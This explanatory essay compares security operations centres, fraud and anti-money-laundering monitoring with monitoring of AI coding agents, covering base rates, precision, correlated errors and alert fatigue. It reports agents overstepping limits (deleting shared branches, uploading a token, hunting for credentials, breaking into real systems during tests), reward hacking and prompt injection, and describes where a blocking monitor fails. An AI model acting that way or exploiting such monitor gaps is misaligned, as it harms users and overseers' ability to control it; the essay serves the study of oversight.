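# Security operations centres and fraud detection as models for monitoring AI agents

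## How security centres, fraud teams and AI monitors work

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its computers for attacks and respond to them. Banks have similar teams for fraud and money laundering, which rely on transaction monitoring, the automated checking of payments and accounts. Both kinds of team search an enormous amount of ordinary activity for a small amount of deliberate harm. Companies that use AI agents have recently taken on a similar job. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by acting on a computer, running commands and editing files. A company may run many agents at once (an agent fleet), far too many for its staff to watch directly.

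Security centres, fraud teams and AI monitors all follow much the same basic path. Activity leaves a record, and a rule or a model flags some records as worth checking. Each flag is called an alert. The alert then goes through triage, a quick decision to close it, investigate it or pass it on. The steps after triage differ a good deal between a login, a card payment, a cash deposit and a session with a coding agent.

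### An unusual login

Suppose an employee's account signs in from Leeds at 9 am and from Singapore 40 minutes later. The login service logs each sign-in with the account, time, network address and device. Neither entry is alarming alone. The SOC copies logs from many machines into one central system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), where rules check the combined records. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of big companies taking in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

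The two logins together set off a rule for "impossible travel". Microsoft, whose security software includes such a rule, defines the pattern as activity by one user in two places within less time than the journey would take. The software also builds a baseline for each user, so that it alerts only on stronger signs of a break-in. A related rule, which Microsoft calls "atypical travel", flags sign-ins from places far apart, at least one of which may be unusual for that user.

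An analyst, usually a junior one, picks up the alert. One innocent explanation is a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another location, so that somebody in Leeds appears to be in Singapore. The analyst can compare the address with a list of the company's own VPNs and check whether the employee is on a register of travelling staff; Microsoft's *How To* guide to risky logins suggests keeping both. If neither explains the alert, the analyst next checks what else came from the same address, and whether the account downloaded data or changed administrative settings.

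In most such cases, the analyst either dismisses the alert or confirms that an intruder has the account, then resets the password and blocks the user. Some cases fall in between, such as when a company has hired a tester to try to break in. The rule fired correctly, but nothing is wrong. This is a benign trigger, which Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* calls a "benign true positive".

An organisation can formally declare a confirmed break-in an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends writing down the criteria in advance and declaring an incident when events meet them. Staff then estimate its severity and urgency. NIST advises prioritising incidents by the importance of the affected system and the stage the attack has reached, rather than by order of arrival, because there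 are never enough staff. Declaring an incident brings in other people, from lawyers to the owners of the affected systems, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

### A card payment

Card fraud teams have far less time. When a customer pays an online shop, the shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank's software scores the payment for risk, using details such as the amount, the type of shop, the device, the delivery country and the customer's recent spending. Using thresholds the bank has set in advance, the software approves payments with low scores, refuses those with high scores and may require an extra check for those in between, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. No person looks at the payment before the bank replies, and the process normally takes a second or two, not counting any extra check.

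When a bank refuses a genuine customer's card payment, the customer often reports the problem at once. A fraudulent payment that the bank approves may go unnoticed until the cardholder sees it on a statement weeks later and disputes it. The bank then investigates, normally refunds the customer if the claim is valid, and may take the money back from the shop's bank through a chargeback. This process also gives the fraud team evidence about its earlier decision. Who bears the loss depends on the card network's rules and on how the shop checked the buyer's identity.

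### A series of cash deposits

Money laundering looks different from fraud to a bank, because the account holder has usually authorised every transaction. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people split their deposits to stay under that threshold, which is called structuring. NCUA (2025), the US regulator of credit unions, says a bank's monitoring should be able to detect it. A rule that flags only days with more than $10,000 in cash would miss a customer who pays in $3,000 in cash ten times in 15 days. The manual for US bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, therefore gives examples of filters that add up smaller sums over a period.

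The alert goes to an investigator, who has days or weeks to work on it. The investigator reads what the bank knows about the customer, goes through the account history and perhaps searches the news. The unusual activity may have a good explanation, such as a house sale, an inheritance or a gift. If the investigator finds none, they write up the findings with a recommendation, and a designated person or committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit.

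A bank must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve money laundering. It does not have to prove a crime, and FFIEC says that investigating the underlying crime is a matter for law enforcement. The bank has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious rather than from the initial alert. Urgent cases also need an immediate phone call to the authorities. FFIEC advises banks to record their reasons when they decide not to file, though the law does not require this, according to JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*, a legal summary of guidance issued in October 2025.

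Nobody at the bank is allowed to tell the customer about the report. The account may stay open, sometimes because the police have asked the bank not to close it. If the activity continues, the bank reviews it again and files further reports. The bank may never learn whether there was a crime.

Card fraud detection and anti-money-laundering work both take place in banks and begin with transaction monitoring, but they are quite different. The customer in a card fraud case is normally the victim and has every reason to complain, and the bank's main tool is to refuse the payment. In anti-money-laundering work, the customer is the suspect, nobody in the transaction wants to draw attention to it, and the bank produces a confidential report.

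### A coding agent's session

Coding agents work in a loop that may run for hours. The model reads the user's request and issues a tool call, which is an instruction to run a command, edit a file or fetch a web page. It then receives the result and chooses the next step. The transcript records what the agent saw, wrote and did. A monitor is a rule, classifier or AI model that reads this activity and flags suspected misbehaviour. A blocking monitor decides whether to allow an action before it runs, while an offline monitor reads the transcript afterwards.

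Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that can block actions by the company's coding agent, and gives examples adapted from Anthropic's log of real incidents. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

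Auto mode lets the agent list files or edit code inside the project without a check, because these steps change nothing or are easy to undo. A command like the deletion goes to a classifier, an AI model that first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If this first pass flags the command, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning at length. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to talk it into a bad decision. It should block the deletion here because the request was vague, the deletion could not be reversed, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

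After a block, the session continues and the agent receives a refusal with a reason, so it can look for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in all, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it shuts the process down. Other blocking monitors are stricter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, used in tests of its models' hacking skills, that watches for attempts to break out of the test environment. At the first flag, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

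Later, an offline monitor may read the transcript. Some monitors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold for an alert. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that one of the monitors it uses on its own staff's agents flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read. Another automated stage discarded 95% of those flags and summarised the most worrying of the rest. Researchers then read around 50 transcripts a week. If one shows something serious, they report it on the company's internal chat, and staff decide how much effort it deserves. They may undo the damage, search for similar cases, or change the monitors or the model's training.

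### Misbehaviour and misuse

Misbehaviour here means that an agent does something its user or operator did not authorise and would not want. Some of it is destructive, such as the branch deletion and an agent's attempt to alter the structure of a live database, both recorded in Anthropic's incident log. Some of it leaks data, as when one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. Agents also exceed their permissions. After a login error, one began searching the system for other credentials it could use.

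AI developers train models by rewarding success, but a model can learn to cheat by earning the reward without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after it began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The same model had learned to add excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. An agent that reward hacks in ordinary work may deliver something that passes every check but doesn't do what the user needed.

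An agent can behave this way without malice. Anthropic lists four possible causes: too much eagerness to help, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads (prompt injection), and a model pursuing a goal of its own. It built the classifier mainly around eagerness and mistakes, for which it had real examples, and wrote that it was not seeing models pursue their own goals in practice at the time. By August 2026, its view of its models was somewhat more negative. Several had broken into real computer systems during tests, and Anthropic preliminarily found that they had been reckless in pursuing a narrow task and may have explained away signs that the systems were real.

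Misuse differs from misbehaviour in that a person wants the harm and uses the AI to cause it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security writer's reading of Anthropic's report, mentions attackers who take over a customer's account and turn the model against the customer's own systems. The model may be doing exactly what it was told, so a monitor looking for misuse has to judge the person's purpose. A monitor looking for misbehaviour has to compare the agent's actions with what the person asked for. Prompt injection shares features with both, because an outsider wants the harm and the user does not.

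### Four rates

In every setting, activity is either harmful or harmless, and it either raises an alert or does not, so there are four possible results.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | A: caught | B: missed |
| **Harmless** | C: false alarm | D: rightly left alone |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The base rate is the share of all activity that is harmful, (A + B) / (A + B + C + D).
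- The detection rate is the share of harmful activity that raises an alert, A / (A + B).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that raises an alert, C / (C + D).
- Precision is the share of alerts that point to real harm, A / (A + C).

Benign triggers belong in box C, even though the rule did its job.

Anthropic tested its blocking monitor on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls, or about 40. It missed 17% of the 52 actions, or about nine, so its detection rate was 83%. The quick pass alone would have caught about 93% of the 52, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Precision cannot be calculated from these figures because it depends on the base rate (how common such actions are in normal use) as well as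 the detection and false positive rates, and the 52 actions were collected separately from the ordinary calls. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation.

Published false-positive rates can differ in what they count. Ndichu and colleagues define the rate as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst wrongly judges malicious. This is a reasonable measure of an analyst's work, but it isn't comparable to a rate counted over all activity, because it covers only alerts that already exist. The same survey cites a measurement from one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, which is a precision of roughly one in 10,000.

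### The settings side by side

| | Security centre | Card fraud | Money laundering | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversary** | An outside attacker or a dishonest insider | A thief with someone else's card details | The customer, or someone using the customer's account | Often nobody; sometimes the agent itself, or an outsider who planted instructions |
| **Who suffers the loss** | The organisation and the people whose data it holds | The bank, the shop or the cardholder | Victims of the underlying crime and the public | The user, the company running the agent, or outsiders whose systems it reaches |
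| **Time to decide** | Minutes to days | A second or two | Weeks | Seconds for a blocking monitor; hours or days for an offline one |
| **How the truth comes out** | Investigation, visible damage or a report from outside | The cardholder disputes the payment | Through law enforcement, often without the bank hearing | The user notices, a reviewer reads the transcript, or a later search finds it |

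A company that has kept its transcripts can later run very large searches of this kind, called look-backs. After its models' break-ins came to light in 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million old transcripts for signs of internet access, then had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search again found the four incidents staff already knew about, one of which had gone unnoticed since January.

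## Why most alarms about rare events are false

A monitor can judge almost every action correctly and still raise mostly false alarms. This happens when harmful actions are so rare that the tiny share of harmless actions it wrongly flags outnumbers all the harmful ones.

Medical tests have the same problem. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people also test positive. Somebody with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. Most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

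Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

**Precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)**

Here b × d is the share of all activity that is harmful and raises an alert, and (1 − b) × f is the share that is harmless and raises one. When harm is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so for half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate f has to be about as small as b × d.

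### Intrusions and card fraud

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this formula to computer security. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records and suffers two attempted intrusions a day. Each attempt leaves traces in about 10 records, so the base rate is 20 in a million.

Suppose a detector catches every one of those 20 records and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000. It raises 20 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of about 66%. If it catches only 70% of the harmful records, precision falls to 58%. But if it catches all of them and wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and precision falls to 2%. The false-positive rate matters much more here than the detection rate.

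Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. At those rates, between one in 10 and one in 1,000 alarms would have been real. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour did worst, while the best of those that looked for known attacks came close to the required rate. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was a guess, but the basic problem has lasted. Ndichu and colleagues still consider it a main cause of alert fatigue, in which reviewers become less careful after long runs of mostly false alerts.

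The formula also shows why a lack of alarms is weak evidence that a monitor works. In Axelsson's network, a broken detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of records correctly.

Card fraud is more common than the intrusions in this example. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, records about 17 million fraudulent payments among 111 billion made with European cards in 2024, a rate of 0.015%. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, such as online purchases, and 0.003% for payments in person. If a detector caught 83% of fraud and wrongly flagged 0.4% of genuine payments, about 12% of its alarms would be correct for remote payments, but only 0.6% for payments in person.

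The official rate covers only fraudulent payments that went through. A bank's software also screens the attempts it stops, so its base rate is somewhat higher.

### A fleet of agents

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, and 10 of those actions are harmful. The company's monitor has the 83% detection rate and 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode. It would raise about eight true alarms a day and 40,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 4,800 would be real. If each alarm took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 400 people working eight-hour days to review them all.

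Catching all 10 harmful actions would hardly improve precision. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 8 in 10 million, almost 5,000 times lower than 0.4%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate was below this target would require testing the monitor on about 3.6 million harmless actions without a single false alarm.

Counting sessions rather than actions doesn't solve the problem. If a session contains 100 actions and each harmless one has an independent 0.4% chance of raising an alarm, about a third of harmless sessions will have at least one false alarm. Real alarms are likely to cluster in fewer sessions than this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, have included a block by auto mode. Some of those blocks were presumably correct.

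### Adding a second check

The company could send every alarm to a second check and keep only those that it also flags. Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. The second check is then no more likely to flag a harmless action, or miss a harmful one, when the first check has made the same mistake.

The second check would then clear all but 160 of the 40,000 false alarms and keep about seven of the eight true ones. Precision would rise from one in 4,800 to one in 24. A third independent check would leave less than one false alarm a day, though the three together would miss 43% of the harmful actions.

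In practice, a case that is hard for one check is often hard for another. If the second check also flags one in 10 of the harmless actions that the first check wrongly flagged, 4,000 false alarms remain, which is 25 times as many as if the checks' errors were independent. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, all 40,000 remain.

A company can also let either check raise the alarm, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. Correlated errors weaken this arrangement too. Anthropic has figures from a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one dangerous command during a coding session and could approve or refuse it. Auto mode judged the same commands. The testers refused 143 of them, or 13.6%, and auto mode missed 116. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only six.

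That gap is larger than chance would usually produce. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both people and the classifier for the same reasons. Counting the testers' refusals as well as auto mode's would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

A second check can be useful even if it isn't independent of the first. Auto mode's second pass uses the same model and material as its first, yet it removes about 95% of the first pass's false alarms. It also causes some extra misses.

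### Which alarms are worth reviewing

Low precision can be acceptable if missing a harmful action costs far more than a review. Let p be the probability that a particular action is harmful, given what the monitor has seen. Let c be the cost of a review, and H the harm that the review would avoid if the action is harmful. The review costs c and saves p × H on average, so it is worth doing when p × H is greater than c. In other words, the monitor should raise an alert when:

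**p > c / H**

If a review costs $10 and reviewing a true alarm would avoid $100,000 of damage, the threshold for reviewing an alarm is a one in 10,000 chance that it is true. The fleet's alarms would then be worth reviewing on average, even though more than 99.9% of them are false. Each day, the company would spend about $400,000 on reviews and avoid about $830,000 of damage.

H should include only the harm that a review would prevent. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions, H is half as large and the threshold doubles. If the data has already leaked by the time anyone looks, H may be close to zero. The cost c also varies. When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way, so a false-positive rate that would overwhelm human reviewers may be tolerable for an automatic block.

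*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes two mistakes a security team can make: acting on every signal, which is expensive because so many are false, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector useless.

The cost rule assumes that the company can always buy another review for $10. Suppose instead that it has enough staff for only 200 reviews a day. If all 40,000 alarms have passed the threshold, the rule can't be used to decide which 200 to review. Reviewers who picked 200 at random each day would find a real case about once every 24 days.

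Reviewers would do better to rank alarms by the expected harm avoided per minute of review, then work down the list until they run out of time. For example, an alarm with a 2% chance of $10,000 in damage has an expected harm of $200, or $20 a minute if it takes 10 minutes to review. An alarm with a 0.1% chance of $1 million in damage has an expected harm of $1,000, or $50 a minute if it takes 20 minutes. Reviewers should take the second alarm first, even though it is much less likely to be real.

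With ranking, the cut-off depends on what else is in the queue, and it rises when alarms surge. The cost rule is still useful for deciding how many reviewers to employ. If reviewing the alarms just below the cut-off would be worth far more than it costs, the team is too small.

### An unknown and changing base rate

All of these calculations need a probability, and a monitor's score is not one. A score of 8 out of 10 may mean near-certain harm among agents that often misbehave, but a probable false alarm among agents that rarely do.

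Banks know their base rate of fraud fairly well because customers dispute fraudulent payments, and in Europe the rate has been steady. EBA and ECB found practically the same rate in 2023 and 2024. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) reports about nine million fraudulent payments in the euro area in the second half of 2025, 79% of them by card. Dividing the number of fraudulent card payments by the ECB (2026) count of all card payments in that period again gives about 0.015%.

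Companies that run agents have no comparable figure, and random sampling is a poor way to get one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a sample of 100 pieces of work with two defects, where missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. For the fleet above, a random sample of 100 actions would almost never include a harmful one, because reviewers would have to read about a million actions on average to find one.

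The base rate also depends on which model the agents use. Anthropic commissioned a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios on several models, 10 times each. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but even a much smaller gap would change the base rate for a company that switched models.

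A new version of the same model could also change the rate of harmful actions, perhaps overnight. Suppose an update makes the fleet's agents take 1,000 harmful actions a day instead of 10. The monitor now raises 830 true alarms, along with the usual 40,000 false ones. The total has risen by only 2%, which could easily pass for a busy day.

The change is much clearer in the precision, which rises from one in 4,800 to one in 49. Reviewers who read 200 randomly chosen alarms a day would go from finding one real case every few weeks to finding about four a day. This is a good reason to review some alarms at random, even though reviewing only the top-ranked ones would normally find more harm.

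The detection rate may also change when the model is updated, because the new version may misbehave in ways the monitor was not designed to detect. Axelsson described a similar problem with intrusion detectors tested for DARPA, the US military research agency. Their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them.

### Copies of one model

This section has so far treated each action as a separate case. But a fleet often consists of many copies of one model, and copies tend to behave alike in similar situations. If one copy takes "clean up old branches" as permission to delete branches on a shared server, others probably will too. Harm may then come in bursts, with none for weeks and then hundreds of cases in a day after a change to the model or its work.

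A monitor's mistakes also repeat. Suppose it has a 17% chance of missing each of the fleet's 10 harmful actions. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all 10 is about one in 50 million. But if all 10 actions are of the same type, and the monitor either recognises that type or doesn't, the chance of missing all 10 is 17%. The expected number of misses is 1.7 in both cases, so the two can't be distinguished by their average detection rate.

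In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. In one type of case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Running a second copy of the same monitor would help little with mistakes like these. Given the same input and instructions, the two copies' judgements differ only through randomness in how the model generates its answer. Repeating the check can average out that randomness, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that both copies share. A different model may do better, although it could have learned some of the same errors from similar training data. A company can test this by counting how many of one monitor's misses the other catches, as with the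 116 commands above.

Similar cases also make a test less informative than the same number of independent cases would. If a test has n cases in groups of m, and the correlation within each group is r, a standard estimate of its effective size is n / (1 + (m − 1) × r). A test of 10,000 actions in groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.1, is therefore only about as informative as a test of 900 independent actions.

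Repetition among false alarms helps reviewers because, once they understand one case, they can search for nearly identical ones and may settle thousands with a single decision.

### When misbehaviour is common

Harmful actions may be far more common than one in a million. Agents often misread instructions or do more than the user asked, and if this is common enough, many of the alarms will be real.

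Anthropic's figures give this objection some support. In May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to grade coding sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The model checked for harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand. Both rates are more than 100 times higher than one in 4,800, though they are for whole sessions and so aren't directly comparable to the fleet's alarms.

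By the formula, most alarms are real (precision is above 50%) only when the base rate of harm is above f / (d + f). For the monitor in the fleet example, that threshold is about 0.5%, or one action in 210. The table applies the same monitor to 10 million actions a day, using invented base rates for three types of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
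| Small step beyond the user's request | 1 in 100 | 83,000 | 39,600 | 68% |
| Careless destructive command | 1 in 10,000 | 830 | 40,000 | 2% |
| Deliberate sabotage | 1 in 10 million | 0.83 | 40,000 | 0.002% |

A monitor can have high precision and still barely distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of a stress test, describes 253 actions by an agent in auto mode, 142 of them harmful. Auto mode blocked 49 actions, and 27 of those blocks were correct, a precision of 55%. But it blocked 19% of the harmful actions and 20% of the harmless ones, so a block gave almost no information about whether an action was harmful. Precision reached 55% only because 56% of all the actions were harmful.

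The objection is therefore right about small oversteps, where false alarms are not the main difficulty. The company in the table has to handle 83,000 real cases every day and misses another 17,000. It would do better to change the agent's training, instructions or permissions than to review these cases one by one. Almost every alarm about sabotage, however, would still be false. Axelsson recommended separating types of intrusion because some are harder to detect than others, and companies have the same reason to measure each type of agent misbehaviour separately. A single figure for all alarms would mostly reflect small oversteps, and could look good even if the monitor had never caught a saboteur.

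## Where floods of false alarms come from and how they are cut

Most alarms that security and fraud teams receive are false, partly because real harm is rare. Rules also often fire on activity that looks like an attack but is a normal part of the organisation's work. And the people who pass alerts on may be penalised for missing a real case but not for sending too many false ones. A team can do more about the last two causes than about the rarity of harm.

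### Correct alerts about legitimate activity

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, studied what security staff mean when they complain about false alarms. They surveyed 20 practitioners, 14 of whom agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. They then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate.

The researchers concluded that most of these alarms were benign triggers. One interviewee described a rule that flags versions of Java with known security holes. Many companies run old versions of Java, so the SOC gets a flood of alerts that nobody will act on. A more accurate detector would not help, because the rule is already right every time.

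The interviews were too few to show how common benign triggers are. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (USENIX Security, 2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues counted them by sorting 14.4 million network alerts by cause. The alerts were from December 2020 to July 2022 at a US supercomputing centre whose SOC has nine staff. This is the centre where only about 0.01% of alerts pointed to a real attack.

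| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Security firms hired by the centre to test its defences set off 2.7 million of the benign triggers. Another 1.4 million came from websites hosted on the centre's own machines under outside addresses. Such sites can indicate a break-in, but these mostly belonged to joint projects with other organisations.

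The researchers counted an alert as a benign trigger only when they had clear evidence, so the true share may be higher than 49%. But the category also includes about 2.6 million notices that the logging software had failed, which had nothing to do with suspicious activity. Without those, benign triggers would make up about 31% of all alerts.

The failed attempts were mostly scans, in which outsiders probe many machines for a way in. Scans are hostile, but an analyst can rarely do anything useful about them. The centre's software automatically blocked the sources of many scan alerts. This handled 45% of all alerts and left nearly 14,000 a day.

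The SOC had to find three successful attacks in 19 months. Those three produced all 1,114 alerts about successful attacks, and one of them produced 1,101. In that attack, the intruder entered a database server through an account with no password, then used the server to scan other machines. The 0.01% figure therefore depends heavily on how many alerts one intruder happened to trigger.

### Penalties for misses but not for false alarms

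Some of the SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues visited monitor other companies' networks for a fee. Staff there said they passed doubtful alarms on to customers because they worried about fines or looking incompetent. One said most analysts were "afraid not to raise them to the customer".

Banks have a similar incentive when they report suspected money laundering. The economist Előd Takáts analysed it in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), using a model with two players, a bank and a government:

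1. The bank decides whether to pay for a check on a transaction. The check gives an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is money laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to report the transaction, which costs it some staff time.
3. The government sees whether there is a report, but not how suspicious the bank was. It then decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government finds laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting a legitimate transaction.

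Suppose 10 out of 1,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. The check marks 108 transactions as suspicious, nine of them correctly, and clears the other 892, one of which is laundering. If the bank reports only the 108, one report in 12 is of actual laundering.

The bank saves money by reporting a transaction whenever:

**q × I × F > c**

Here q is the chance that the transaction is laundering, I is the chance that the government would discover the laundering without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of reporting. For a transaction that the check has cleared, q is one in 892. But if I is 10% and a report costs $50, reporting even a cleared transaction is cheaper than not reporting it when the fine is above about $446,000.

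The bank then reports all 1,000, so the government learns nothing from the reports. Investigators with time for 108 cases would find about one case of laundering instead of nine. Very small fines don't work either. If each check costs $20, a bank facing a fine below about $28,000 would rather not check at all. As fines increase, prosecutions therefore rise at first and later fall. Takáts recommended lower fines, or a fee for each report to make banks more selective.

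### Suspicious activity reports today

Takáts compared the model with US data from 1996 to 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities.

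FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022.

Investigators do use suspicious activity reports, however. About one in 10 of the criminal investigations the US tax agency opened in 2025 began with one, and its investigators searched the database of bank reports in 94% of their cases. In a survey of about 1,400 users of the database, 90% said it helped them find new leads, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

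These figures show how many investigations use the reports, not how many reports are useful. The FBI linked about 20,000 suspicious activity reports to people it was investigating in five major programmes, equal to 0.4% of a year's filings. Hundreds of other agencies search the same database, so the share of reports that help somebody is higher, but FinCEN's review does not give that share.

Banks must also file a different kind of report, the currency transaction report, for every large cash transaction, suspicious or not. How often law enforcement uses these reports is therefore weak evidence about false alarms, though critics of the system sometimes cite the low rate. Two members of Congress noted in a June 2026 letter that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of them, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026).

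The extreme form of Takáts's model, in which reports become worthless, doesn't describe the US today. One reason is that the government in the model learns only whether a report exists. A real report includes names and a written account, so an investigator who already has a suspect can search millions of reports for that name, and extra reports hinder the search very little.

False alarms are more of a problem for someone reading through reports to find new suspects. The IRS takes part in teams that do this in 94 federal court districts. False alarms could be making these teams' work much harder by diluting the useful reports, even while the number of successful searches keeps growing.

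Pressure on banks doesn't always make their reports worse. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and not only low-quality ones. In the model's terms, these banks may have had too little reason to look for suspicious transactions before they were inspected.

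US regulators nevertheless want fewer needless reports. AML Intelligence (2025) describes guidance from October 2025 meant to stop banks spending money on reports that don't help law enforcement, including some about structuring. FinCEN also proposed new rules in April 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reads as a signal that regulators should pursue significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones. This would weaken the incentive to report everything, though a needless report would cost no more than it does now.

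Card issuers have much better incentives because they pay for both missed fraud and false alarms. Suppose an issuer would lose $200 on a fraudulent payment, while refusing a genuine one would cost it an average of $10 in lost fees and customers who switch to another card. It should refuse a payment only if the chance of fraud is above about 5%. If false alarms cost it nothing, it would do best to refuse every payment with any risk of fraud.

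A company that monitors its own agents is like the card issuer, since it pays for the reviews and the interrupted work. But its safety team may behave more like the bank if managers blame the team for every miss while other departments bear the cost of false alarms.

### Tuning rules and removing duplicates

A few rules often cause most false alarms, so the simplest way to cut false alarms is to change or retire those rules. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) breaks down 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network under attack. Three rules, for email logins, encrypted connections and generic network warnings, raised 981 of the 1,022 harmless alerts but only three of the 225 alerts about the attack. Retiring them would have removed 96% of the false alarms and 1% of the true ones.

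This would still be risky, because a rule that has never caught anything may be the only one that would catch a certain kind of attack. The login rule raised no true alerts in this sample, but intruders used existing accounts in seven of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined.

Sometimes a SOC has to keep a rule that produces many false alarms. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm about a database attack. Turning off the rule would have left the customer exposed to real attacks, so the SOC would have needed a narrower rule that could distinguish a furniture order from a database command.

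Overloaded analysts may instead suppress a whole class of alerts. Ndichu and colleagues warn that this creates blind spots that attackers can exploit. It is safer to write an exception for a particular rule and machine, with an expiry date. For example, a SOC could write one for a hired security tester and remove it when the test ends.

Merging repeated alerts is less risky because it doesn't require anyone to decide that an alert is harmless. If one outside address scans 200 machines, the analyst needs only one alert. But the merged alert has to keep the details. At the supercomputing centre, the software recorded that a scan had happened but not which machines it had reached, so the researchers could not identify the target in almost half of the alerts.

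Matching the alerts with the centre's much larger logs of network connections recovered many of the missing targets, raising the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre can keep those logs for only two years, so the information is lost for older alerts.

### Adding context and grouping alerts

An analyst often closes a benign trigger after learning one fact about the organisation. At one SOC in the interview study, analysts saw a huge amount of an unusual type of network traffic that the networking team couldn't explain. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

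Similarly, the supercomputing centre's most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the automatic blocking and had not documented. If an organisation keeps an accurate, up-to-date list of its own scanners, planned tests and recent changes, software can check each alert against it before an analyst sees it. However, an intruder who takes over a listed machine may escape notice because of its exemption.

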